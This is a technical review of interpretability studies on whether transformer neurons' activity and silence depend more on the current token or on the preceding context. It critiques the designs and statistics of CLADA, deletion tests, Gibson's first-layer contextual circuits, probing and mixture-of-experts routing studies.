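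These errors make the t-statistic of 22 less trustworthy than it would normally be, but they don't prove that the prefix effect is absent. Someone should rerun the analysis from the activations before relying on the coefficients.

### Surprisal and entropy

The second half of the study asks whether unexpected text weakens the influence of the opening. For a current token $t$ after prefix $c$, surprisal is

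$$s = -\log P(t \mid c)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it saw the token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid c)\,\log P(v \mid c)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model assigns most of the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

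In news texts, higher surprisal and higher entropy were both associated with a smaller shift towards B. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because unexpected tokens activate extra neurons, which disrupt the pattern set by the prefix. They report no significant effect of either measure in random sequences and conclude that the mechanism is specific to natural language.

The entropy result contradicts that conclusion. In random sequences, entropy had a coefficient of −0.36, three times as large as the one for news. Its t-statistic was −4.38, which would occur by chance about once in 80,000 tests, but the text gives a p-value above 0.1. If the t-statistic is a misprint, the conclusion may stand, but the cosine table has nearly the same t-statistic, −4.25. The text also attributes coefficients of −0.07 and −0.35 to the CKA table, when they are in the cosine table.

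The effect of surprisal in news texts is clearer, with a t-statistic of about −8, but its interpretation depends on where token 2,049 came from. If the token came from text A, it is the same in all six hybrids, so its surprisal can vary within a pair only because the opening changed. If the model generated the token, it may differ between hybrids. Because rare words tend to have high surprisal, the coefficient could then partly reflect which word the model was reading.

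CLADA's own formula also seems to work against the explanation. The method skips neurons whose output falls below a threshold, which it sets at each token to

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{base}}\left[1 + 0.80\cdot\mathbb{1}(s > \tau_s) + 0.12\cdot\mathbb{1}(H > \tau_H)\right]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\tau_s$ and $\tau_H$ are the median surprisal and entropy in the sequence so far. The numbers 0.80 and 0.12 are the regression coefficients for news texts, with the minus signs removed. At a surprising token the threshold rises by 80%, so the method uses fewer neurons where, according to the explanation, it should use more.

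CLADA's benchmark scores don't help settle this. For Llama 2 7B, they are 44.83 on MMLU, 73.53 on Winogrande and 13.18 on the maths test GSM8K. Ma and colleagues reported the same three scores for their earlier method, which had no surprisal or entropy terms.

Yang and colleagues also present an $R^2$ of 0.17 as the first formal connection between the efficiency of language models and the N400 and P600, two electrical brain responses to language. But the regressions use no brain recordings, and the 0.17 comes from the random sequences, for which Yang and colleagues report no significant effect of surprisal or entropy.

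### Why the prefix can't be ranked against the token

Even with flawless statistics, the experiment would measure only one of the two effects. If token 2,049 came from text A, comparing A with A′ measures the effect of context. Measuring the effect of the token would require changing it while keeping the preceding 2,048 tokens the same, which Yang and colleagues did not do. Texts A and B usually differ at token 2,049, but they also differ throughout their prefixes, so comparing them can't isolate the token's effect.

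Suppose that A and B have a similarity of 0.30, and that replacing half of A raises it to 0.36. The shift is 0.2. Changing only A's final token to match B's might raise the similarity to 0.60, which would make the token far more important than the opening, or only to 0.31. The regression would be identical in both cases, and only a crossed design would distinguish them.

The experiment may also understate the influence of context, because it never changes the most recent 1,024 tokens. Those include the current sentence, which probably affects the neurons more than an opening several pages back. The results are therefore compatible with a prefix effect much larger than the one measured, and equally with a token effect that is larger than that prefix effect.

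Yang and colleagues also support their claim by removing parts of CLADA. With the complete method, Llama's summaries on XSum kept 99.5% of the full model's score. They kept 76.3% without the part based on the prefix, and 98.3% without the part based on surprisal and entropy. But this doesn't compare the prefix with the current token, because surprisal depends on both and entropy depends on the prefix alone.

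The results are also only indirect evidence about silent neurons. Llama 3 8B uses SwiGLU, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, and this experiment sets no threshold for counting a neuron as silent. Because large activations dominate the cosine, the similarity to B could rise even if the same neurons stayed silent. Comparing which neurons are active in A and A′ under a stated threshold would show whether the opening changes which neurons are silent or only how strongly the others respond.

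## Removing earlier words and watching single neurons

The CLADA experiment reduced each pair of texts to one similarity score for a whole layer, so it can't show which neurons responded to the new opening. To explain individual neurons, researchers find text that strongly activates a neuron, remove some of the words and measure how much of the activation is left.

These tests suggest that context matters more in later layers. They are less informative about silence, because nearly all of them start from the rare texts in which a neuron is most active.

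### Activation trajectories

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. For every neuron, they took the 20 training texts that activated it most, each 1,024 tokens long. In each text, they found the token with the highest activation, then removed the words before it step by step.

If $t$ is that token and $c_k$ is the last $k$ tokens before it, the activation trajectory is

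$$T(k) = \frac{h(t, c_k)}{h_{\max}}$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the training data. The current token never changes, so any change in $T$ must come from the loss of earlier text or from the shift in position that this causes.

Foote and colleagues averaged the trajectories of 100 neurons in each layer. Neurons in early layers needed only a short prefix to become active, while those in later layers needed a much longer one and had shallower curves. The paper plots these curves but doesn't give a typical prefix length for each layer.

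The average curves are smooth, but individual neurons usually change in jumps. One neuron in layer 4 responded to texts about reptiles. Its trajectories were identical over the five tokens of "category: reptiles" and then jumped wherever "idae" occurred, as in "Gekkonidae", a family of geckos. The distance to "idae" varied between texts, so this neuron depended more on a particular earlier token than on a fixed amount of text.

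A smooth average across neurons can be misleading. Suppose that half the neurons in a layer need two earlier tokens, the other half need 20, and each is silent until it has them. With ten tokens of context, the average activation is half the maximum because half the neurons are fully active and the rest are silent.

The model's activation function, SoLU, also complicates the results. It discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, so removing a word could lower one neuron's activation by raising that of others. Foote and colleagues chose this model because its neurons are easier to interpret, and they warn that their method may work less well on ordinary transformers.

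### Deleting the first, last or a random token

An earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), studied a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students first looked for patterns in the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 neurons, and they found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the texts often shared their last word. One neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning. One neuron in the last layer responded to texts about television shows, which ended in different words.

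Geva and colleagues then took 100 neurons from each layer and the 50 texts that most activated each one. They deleted the first, the last or a random token and measured the relative change in activation. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. They plot these changes but don't give exact figures.

It is tempting to treat the last-token deletion as a measure of the token effect. But when a text loses its last token, the measurement moves to the one before. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the test compares

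$$h(x_n,\; x_1 \dots x_{n-1}) \quad\text{with}\quad h(x_{n-1},\; x_1 \dots x_{n-2})$$

Both the current token and the prefix have changed, so the difference isn't a token effect.

Deleting the first token keeps the current token the same but changes the context very little. A text about television is still about television without its first word. The result therefore doesn't show that the current token matters more than the prefix as a whole. Geva and colleagues also split the training texts into sentences, so the test couldn't detect any influence from earlier sentences.

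### Predicting a neuron from the current token alone

Another approach keeps the earlier words and measures how well the current token predicts a neuron's activation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made these predictions with a lookup table, as a baseline for explanations that GPT-4 wrote of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The table stores a neuron's average activation for each token, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

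This correlation has a useful interpretation. Let $\bar h(t)$ be the average activation at token $t$ over all the prefixes it follows. If the averages and the correlation $r$ come from the same text, then

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\bar h(t)\right)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(h(t,c)\right)}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in activation that comes from differences between tokens. With a correlation of 0.5, the token accounts for a quarter of the variation. The other three quarters is variation between appearances of the same token, so it must come from context or position.

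The table can still attribute an effect of the context to the current token. Suppose a neuron activates only in texts about farming, whatever the current token is. If 90% of the appearances of "hectare" are in such texts, the table will predict high activation at "hectare" even though the word itself has no effect.

Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores for GPT-4's explanations were generally low and fell with depth, averaging 0.147 in layer 10. A low score could mean that context matters in a complicated way or that the explanation was bad. Neurons that the lookup table failed to predict were more revealing. Bills and colleagues found many of their non-trivial neurons by looking for such failures, including some neurons that respond to similes.

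Foote and colleagues measured a similar baseline in all six layers of their model. Their table stored each token's maximum activation instead of its average. They built the table from ten texts per neuron and tested it on ten others. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They also built a second table that required a match on both the current token and the five tokens before it.

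| Layer | Token only: precision | Token only: recall | With five earlier tokens: precision | With five earlier tokens: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that the table predicted. Token-only precision is most relevant here because each false prediction marks a place where a neuron didn't fire at a token that had made it fire elsewhere. On average, 55% of the predictions were false in layer 0 and 80% in layer 5. Since the token was the same, the difference must come from context or position.

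These percentages probably exaggerate the role of context. The table stores the maximum, so a single strong response to "the" makes the table predict firing at every "the". A neuron at 49% of its maximum also counts as not firing, although it is still clearly active.

The token still mattered in every layer. Between 78% and 90% of firings occurred at tokens that had made the same neuron fire in the first ten texts. This is consistent with the token limiting where a neuron can fire and the context determining whether it does. But common words may account for some of this overlap, because a neuron that fired on many of them in the first ten texts will encounter the same words in every other text.

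Adding the previous five tokens raised precision to 0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5. Six tokens were therefore nearly enough to predict whether an early neuron would fire, but were somewhat less reliable for a late one. This evidence covers only the few firings that the table could predict. Unrelated texts rarely share the same six tokens in a row, so many of the matches may have come from repeated boilerplate where the earlier text also matched.

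Some neurons' activity hardly depends on the current token. Foote and colleagues found one that responded to many unrelated tokens, provided they were part of a sequence that had already appeared in the text. The current token alone is not enough to predict when such a neuron will be active.

### Measurements on newer models

For the closest recent measurement, in *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for the 20 passages that most activated each neuron. Because SwiGLU activations can be negative, they looked for extreme values of both signs.

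They estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the activation without deleting any tokens. To do this, they multiplied the token's embedding by the gradient of the activation, the same kind of score that Song and colleagues used for neurons. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three of the model's 32 layers. After that, local context explained them less and less.

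This agrees with the direction of the earlier results, though the change comes sooner. In the 16-layer model, shallow patterns dominated for more than half the network. The two measures are too different to show that Llama's neurons depend more on distant text. A neuron can respond to a shallow pattern, such as a particular last word, and still receive much of its activation from further back.

Attribution and deletion can also give different results. In the earlier example, the neuron has a bias of −1, "bank" adds 0.7 and a passage about rivers adds 0.6. Attribution gives the two similar credit, but removing either one silences the neuron. Arora and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed when they calculate the gradients, so their attributions leave out any effect a word has on where a head attends.

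The published percentages leave out the beginning-of-sequence marker. This is reasonable because the marker is the same in every text, but it received most of the attribution in later layers, so the percentages for those layers describe less than half of the total.

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025), which studied smaller models trained in 2025, seems at first to show the opposite trend. It calculated each unit's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, then used entropy to measure how widely that activation was spread across tokens. In the standard 24-layer models, entropy was highest in the earliest layers, at about 9.3 to 9.5, so units there were the least selective for particular tokens. Entropy fell sharply around layers 5 to 7, then rose to between 8 and 9 near the output.

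This doesn't contradict the other results, because the units are entries of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. High entropy also doesn't imply dependence on context, since a unit with the same activation everywhere has the maximum entropy even though neither the token nor the prefix affects it. The calculation also treats the averages as probabilities, which requires them to be positive, but entries of an ordinary residual stream can be negative.

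The overall trend has exceptions. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the surrounding text, so depth alone isn't enough to tell whether a neuron depends on context.

### How truncation differs from substitution

Truncation removes the start of a text. This moves the remaining tokens to earlier positions and puts a different token first, as in the 13 edited sentences.

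*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons whose activation depends on the token's absolute position in the text. Removing earlier words shifts that position, so it would change such a neuron's activation even if the words themselves had no effect on it.

Truncation also changes how much an attention head copies from the remaining words. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 positions gives each a weight of 0.05. If truncation leaves five positions, each gets 0.2, so the head copies four times as much from each remaining word. The neuron's activation could rise or fall as a result, even though those words haven't changed.

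Substitution, the method of the CLADA experiment, avoids these problems because the text keeps its length. Foote and colleagues used a form of it to find which words mattered. They replaced one earlier token at a time with a padding token and calculated the fraction of the activation that was lost:

$$1 - \frac{h(t, c')}{h(t, c)}$$

Here $c'$ is the prefix containing the padding token. The paper prints the ratio upside down, but its explanation makes the intended ratio clear. For the reptile neuron, this measure peaked at "idae", where the trajectory also jumped. This agreement makes it less likely that the change in position caused the jumps. However, a padding token isn't ordinary text, so replacing a word with another plausible word would be a more natural test.

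Truncation also shows how much of the original prefix is enough to keep a neuron active, while substitution shows whether a different prefix would change the activation. A neuron that needs ten earlier tokens, whatever they are, would appear highly dependent on context under truncation, but substitution would not affect it.

### Why active examples say little about silence

All the deletion tests begin with the texts that activate a neuron most. Geva and colleagues used the top 50 from a collection of about 103 million tokens, and found that between 10% and 50% of the neurons in each layer were active on a typical text. A neuron active at 10% of positions would be active about 10 million times in that collection, so the top 50 would be about one in 200,000 of its active positions. The words that matter in those 50 texts may differ from those that matter when the neuron is weakly active.

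Because the test starts from texts where the neuron's activation is near its maximum, almost any edit that affects the activation will lower it. The test will find words that keep the neuron active, but it will usually miss words that would have silenced it, because the chosen texts do not contain them.

This matters a lot for the neuron that needs both "bank" and a passage about rivers. Suppose one token in 1,000 is "bank", 2% of text is about rivers, and the two are independent.

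| Position | Share of all positions | What would activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" in a passage about rivers | 0.002% | already active |
| "bank" elsewhere | 0.098% | changing the context |
| Another token in a passage about rivers | 1.998% | changing the token |
| Another token elsewhere | 97.902% | changing both |

At 99.9% of the positions where the neuron is silent, changing the context alone would not activate it. An experimenter who started from the active positions might instead conclude that context controls the neuron, because removing the river passage there always silences it. Both results are correct and describe different parts of the same interaction between token and context, but only the first describes the neuron's usual silence.

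Attribution from silent positions can't solve this problem. A ReLU neuron's gradient is zero while its pre-activation is negative, so every token gets zero attribution, including the ones that kept the neuron silent.

Foote and colleagues generated some of the missing evidence but discarded it. They used another language model, DistilBERT, to replace important context words with likely alternatives, then ran the new texts through the model they were studying. They kept only the versions in which the neuron retained more than half its activation. The discarded versions would have shown which changes of context cut the neuron's activation by at least half, and perhaps silenced it.

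Researchers could also start with OpenAI's released data. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the data includes random text samples, the most activating samples, and a list of neurons that are sensitive to truncation. Researchers could edit the random samples to see what makes silent neurons active. They would need to recompute the activations first, because OpenAI later discovered that it had used a slightly different version of GPT-2's activation function. In GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009 and 1% of errors were above about 0.084. Errors of that size hardly affect a strongly active neuron, but they could move a weakly active one across a threshold close to zero.

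Some neurons are rarely silent. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven that were active at 79% to 91% of 512,000 tokens. One was active at 88.4% of them, including "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause, and fell silent at clause boundaries. The texts that activate it most would reveal little about what silences it. Its silent positions don't identify the cause either, because the current token may mark the clause boundary, as a full stop does, or the boundary may be clear only from the preceding words.

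## Tracing context through the weights to first-layer neurons

Deletion tests reveal little about what would activate a silent neuron. Another approach uses the model's weights to calculate how much each earlier word raises or lowers a neuron's input, whether or not the neuron is active. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer version of OpenAI's 2019 model, this nearly separates the effect of the current token from that of the context. It works less well in deeper layers, where neurons' inputs already combine the two.

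### Splitting a neuron's input

Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron's pre-activation splits into a separate term for each thing added to the stream. As Elhage and colleagues show, an attention layer's term splits further, into one for each head. In the first layer of GPT-2, a neuron's pre-activation at position $n$ is therefore

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\left(w \cdot e_t + w \cdot p_n + \sum_h \sum_{i \le n} A^h_{n,i}\; w \cdot M_h x_i\right) + b$$

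Here $w$ is the neuron's input weights, $e_t$ is the current token's embedding, and $p_n$ is a vector that GPT-2 adds to mark the position. $A^h_{n,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to position $i$, $x_i$ is the normalised vector there, and $M_h$ is the fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. $Z$ is the scale that normalisation divides by, and $b$ is a bias.

For a fixed position, the token part is $(w \cdot e_t + w \cdot p_n)/Z + b$. The attention terms, also divided by $Z$, make up the context part.

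Suppose the token part is −1. A ReLU neuron stays silent unless the context part is more than 1. A context part of 0.6 gives a pre-activation of −0.4, so the neuron is silent, while 1.3 gives 0.3, so it is active. At another token, the token part might be 0.4, and the neuron would be active unless the context subtracted at least that much. The token therefore determines how much the context must add to activate the neuron or subtract to silence it. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that maps a pre-activation of −1 to about −0.16, so a neuron with that pre-activation is only approximately silent.

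The split is cleanest in the first layer because each $x_i$ contains only one token's embedding and its position, so each term in the attention sum can be traced to a single token.

However, the attention terms also depend on the current token. Heads copy from it, since the sum includes $i = n$, and it affects the attention weights. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes an extreme case, a neuron that activates when the current token has already appeared far enough back in the text. Neither the token nor the prefix alone is enough to predict this neuron's activity, so its response depends almost entirely on the interaction between them.

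In some models, context has no effect on first-layer neurons. Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives nothing from attention. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that this layer depends only on the current token.

### How normalisation complicates the split

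For any one input, the split is exact because $Z$ is a single number that divides every term. But $Z$ measures the spread of the whole vector's entries, including what attention added, so changing the prefix can change the token part even when the token stays the same.

For example, let $w \cdot e_t + w \cdot p_n$ be −1, the bias −0.5 and $Z$ equal to 2, so that the token part is −1. If the attention terms add up to 2.4 before scaling, the pre-activation is

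$$\frac{-1 + 2.4}{2} - 0.5 = 0.2$$

and the neuron is active. Another prefix might also contribute 2.4 along this neuron's weights, but add more in other directions and raise $Z$ to 3. The pre-activation would then be $1.4/3 - 0.5$, or about −0.03, and the neuron would be silent. Without a bias, a change in $Z$ could never do this, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

This matters less if $Z$ hardly varies. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) treats $Z$ as fixed for a given position and current token, because it varies little between texts. The normalisation step before attention also affects what the heads copy. Gibson's earlier post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, reports that the scale of this normalisation is consistently between 0.15 and 0.175.

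### Six heads that average the surrounding text

Gibson wanted to replace the attention sum with something simple enough to calculate for every word in the vocabulary. This is difficult because the attention weights must sum to one, so the attention given to one word depends on all the others.

The first step is to separate a head's preference for positions from its preference for words. Normalisation mixes the two, so Gibson used an approximation that typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions. The attention that a head gives to position $i$ is then

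$$A_{n,i} \approx \frac{\mathrm{pos}_i \, f(x_i)}{\sum_{j \le n} \mathrm{pos}_j \, f(x_j)}$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the weight position $i$ would get if every token were identical, and $f(x_i)$ measures how strongly the head favours the token there. Gibson calls the set of position weights the head's positional kernel.

The 12 heads in the first layer have different kernels. Three attend mainly to the previous five tokens, which helps to recognise words that the tokenizer has split. Two attend almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token. Six (heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have broad kernels that fade over roughly 50 tokens, and Gibson based the analysis on these.

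The second step deals with the denominator, which depends on every token in the text. For a broad head it is an average over many tokens, so it tends to be stable. If the tokens were independent draws from some distribution, its variance would be

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_j\, f(x_j)\right) = \left(\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_j^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

For a head that spreads its attention evenly over $m$ tokens, $\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_j^2$ is $1/m$. The denominator's standard deviation would be about 14% of a single token's if the head covers 50 tokens, and about 45% if it covers five.

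Words in real text aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators in 1,000 web texts, with the current token set to "the". The denominators clustered around a central value, with the most variation in heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads emphasise stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") to varying degrees, so their denominators depend on how many of these words the text contains. Program code was an outlier for heads 6 and 8.

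The third step is calibration. Gibson ran the model on one text with a typical share of stop words, recorded the six denominators and used them for all other texts. The weights alone would not be enough, because the denominators depend on what ordinary text looks like. Gibson also replaced the six similar kernels with a single median one. The heads' combined contribution to neuron $j$ then becomes

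$$C_j \approx \sum_{i \le n} \mathrm{pos}_i \; c_j(x_i)$$

where $c_j(v)$ is a fixed number for each vocabulary item $v$. This is the linear summary, which Gibson calls the contextual circuit. Every word in the recent text adds or subtracts its own fixed amount, weighted by how far back it is, and word order matters only through that distance.

These amounts determine how much context it takes to activate a neuron. Suppose a word such as "London" has a $c_j$ of 5 and the head spreads its attention evenly over 50 positions. Each occurrence then adds 0.1 to the pre-activation. If the token part is −1 and the other words contribute nothing, the neuron needs more than ten such words among the last 50 tokens to activate.

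This also suggests how neighbouring tokens might share active neurons. Each new token makes up only about a fiftieth of the average, so the context part changes slowly from one position to the next. The activation inertia study's argument from heavily attended tokens did not connect attention weights to neurons. Gibson's analysis does so only for some neurons in the first layer of a small, old model.

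The context part is weaker for roughly the first 50 tokens of a text, because these heads put much of their attention on the end-of-text marker that precedes it, which leaves less for the words.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes similar averaging in a small model. A first-layer head spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole prefix, so its output is approximately the average of one fixed vector per token plus a term for position.

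### A neuron for Commonwealth English

To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson looked for those with large values of $c_j(v)$. The test used the 20th-largest absolute value across the vocabulary, so that a few odd tokens couldn't qualify a neuron. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a threshold of 5 left about 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

Most of these neurons correspond to recognisable topics or styles, such as astronomy, religion, program code and cooking. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, labelled each neuron from the 50 words that contributed most to it, so the labels are only a rough guide.

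Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The words that push it most towards activity include "favour", "centre", "Labour", "BBC" and "London", while those that push it most towards silence include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "GOP". The neuron was silent throughout the calibration text, so Gibson found it without any example of it being active. Unlike the deletion tests, this method also identifies words that keep the neuron silent.

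The paper numbers the neuron inconsistently, as 704 in the main example, 300 in the accuracy plots and "300/704" in the appendix, with the same word list. The earlier post describes 300 and 704 as two neurons that both detect British text but push the residual stream in opposite directions.

To test the approximation, Gibson compared the six heads' predicted and actual contributions in 1,000 random web texts. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation was 0.95, and the predictions left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only 10% unexplained if the predictions had the right average and scale, so some of the error is probably systematic. For example, the method consistently underestimated the context part for a neuron that detects religious text, such as the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words.

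The approximation is therefore good enough to identify what kind of text affects a neuron, but less reliable for predicting whether the neuron will be silent at a particular token. The earlier post reports errors of about ±0.5 at individual points, so if the token part is −1 and the predicted context part is 1.2, the true pre-activation could be from about −0.3 to 0.7.

The test also fixes the current token as "the", so it can't measure the effect of changing that token. The six heads may produce a somewhat different summary when the current token is another word, and the earlier post names this as the main likely source of error. The published accuracy figures cover only the contribution of these heads, which is one part of the neuron's input.

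It is unclear how well the method would work on current models, most of which use rotary position encoding. This encoding rotates vectors inside attention by an amount that depends on position, so how much more a head attends to one word than another could vary with where the words are. Gibson leaves these models out because the effects of position and content cannot be neatly separated in them.

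### Context neurons found by probing

Gurnee and colleagues had found similar neurons two years earlier by looking at the model's activations instead of its weights. They used probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from those activations. Restricting the classifier to one neuron let them find the neuron that best predicted the property.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text and used the averages to predict the text's language, programming language or source. It found context neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, among others. Most were in the middle layers.

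A neuron that is active throughout French text could simply be responding to French words, which would be a token effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the same token in different contexts. For example, the word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but a neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model was active at "return" only in Go code. The current token was always the same, so it can't explain the difference. The texts occurred naturally, so position and nearby words also varied, but this is still one of the clearest examples of context determining whether a neuron is silent.

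The token still matters for some of these neurons. The French neuron was also active at French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons were silent inside comments.

To see whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero. In the smallest model, removing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and hardly changed it on other text. In the largest model, the error on French text rose by only 0.2%, perhaps because larger models spread the function over more neurons.

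Neurons this specialised are probably uncommon. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) examined a middle layer of a model and found that most neurons contribute to the patterns for many topics and languages. This is compatible with the earlier result, because probing selects the one neuron out of thousands that best fits a label. But it makes "the French neuron" a poor guide to how context affects a typical neuron.

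### Why deeper layers are harder

In deeper layers, a neuron's input also includes the outputs of earlier feed-forward layers. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, extend the sum to cover them:

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(w \cdot u_s) + b$$

Each component $s$ writes a fixed vector $u_s$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $c_s$. A component can be an earlier neuron, the token's embedding, the position vector, or one entry of the vector an attention layer assembles before writing to the stream.

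A neuron in a late layer may have tens of thousands of such inputs, and Knittel and Pfister wanted to know how many of them matter. They scored each one by

$$(w \cdot u_s)^2 \; \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_s}{Z}\right)$$

which is the variance of its contribution across many texts. A component scores highly only if its vector lines up with the neuron's weights and its activation varies. They then kept the highest-scoring components, along with the embeddings, and replaced the rest with their average values.

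The experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small gated model from 2024. Keeping 10% of the inputs was usually enough to reproduce a neuron's pre-activation closely. A second test measured how well the reduced input separated tokens where the neuron's activation was above 0.5 from the rest. Scores were on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most layers scored above 0.9 with only 5% of inputs kept, compared with about 0.7 to 0.86 for a random 25%.

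The first layer needed even fewer inputs, and accuracy fell only slightly when Knittel and Pfister kept 1% of them, which in GPT-2 Small is about eight of the 768 entries from attention. They fixed the other entries at their averages, which carry no information about a particular prefix. They conclude that the token and position embeddings dominate this layer. This is consistent with Gibson's results, because the roughly 100 context-sensitive neurons Gibson found make up about 3% of the layer and would barely affect an average over all of it. Together, the results suggest that in GPT-2's first layer the current token largely determines the activity of most neurons, while context strongly influences a small minority.

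In deeper layers, a short list of inputs doesn't reveal whether the token or the context is responsible. Recall the neuron with a bias of −1 that is active only at "bank" in a passage about rivers, when its activation is 0.3. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer receives −0.2 from the current token's embedding and twice the first neuron's activation, with no other input. Ignoring normalisation, its pre-activation is

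$$-0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$$

at "bank" in a river passage, and −0.2 if either the word or the passage is missing. The sum correctly attributes the second neuron's activity to the first one. But the first neuron's output already depends on the pairing of token and context, and there is no unique way to divide the 0.6 between them.

Attention outputs have the same problem. The vectors a deeper head copies contain the context of the positions they come from, and the head may also copy from the current position. The embedding is the only remaining term determined by the token alone, and even its contribution depends on context through $Z$.

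In another test, Knittel and Pfister kept only the most active 5% or 15% of neurons in the earlier layers and set the rest to their average non-firing value. The results hardly changed. A neuron's state therefore depends mostly on the few relevant inputs that are active, so changing the prefix could silence the neuron by silencing one of those inputs.

These tests keep $Z$ from the unmodified run, so some information about the removed inputs remains. They show that the chosen inputs are sufficient, though a smaller set might also work. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. The fit was weaker in the middle layers of Qwen, the only recent model tested.

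The analysis can go further by tracking the token's and the context's contributions separately through every layer. *DePass* (2025) does something similar, carrying separate components of the residual stream forward through attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation. Any such method needs a rule for dividing a nonlinear neuron's output among its inputs, and different rules can give different answers for the same neuron. Changing the token or the prefix and rerunning the model avoids having to choose a rule.

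## Same token or different token: expert routing after a shared prefix

Mixture-of-experts models make it easier to compare the effects of changing the token and changing the prefix. At each token, a router selects which neurons the model will run, before the model computes their activations. Researchers can record these selections directly, without choosing a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent.

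In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts the router chose while a model wrote many versions of one program. The router's choices were much more alike where two versions had the same token than where they had different ones. Even with different tokens, the choices were more alike than random ones, which Hayashi and colleagues attribute to the shared prefix. But the study has no pairs with unrelated prefixes, so it can't show how much of that similarity comes from context.

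### Silence in whole blocks

In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward layers, called experts, take the place of a single large one. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give the standard form:

$$g = Px, \qquad y = \sum_{e \in S} s_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual-stream vector at one position, and $P$ is the router's weight matrix, with one row per expert. $S$ contains the $k$ experts with the highest scores in $g$, and $s_e$ is the weight given to expert $e$. Since $x$ contains information about the token and, through attention, the prefix, either can affect the scores.

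Hayashi and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model with 40 layers. Each layer has 256 experts, and the router selects eight for each token, so the other 97% contribute nothing at that token. Each layer also has one expert that runs at every token, which the researchers excluded.

A neuron in an ordinary ReLU layer falls silent because of its own pre-activation, but a neuron in an unselected expert is silent whatever its weights are, and might have been strongly active if its expert had run. All the neurons in an expert fall silent together. The number of selected experts is fixed, as under top-$k$.

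Neurons inside the selected experts, which use gated layers, can still have activations close to zero. Overlap between sets of experts therefore measures how similar the router's choices are, but not how individual neurons respond.

### The claim that routing ignores context

The idea that the token determines routing goes back to *OpenMoE* (2024), which introduced a family of open mixture-of-experts models. Tokens such as "ed" went to only a few experts, although they occurred in many words and sentences. The router tended to send "can", "will" and "would" to one expert, and "have", "has" and "had" to another. *OpenMoE* calls this context-independent specialization. It found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral.

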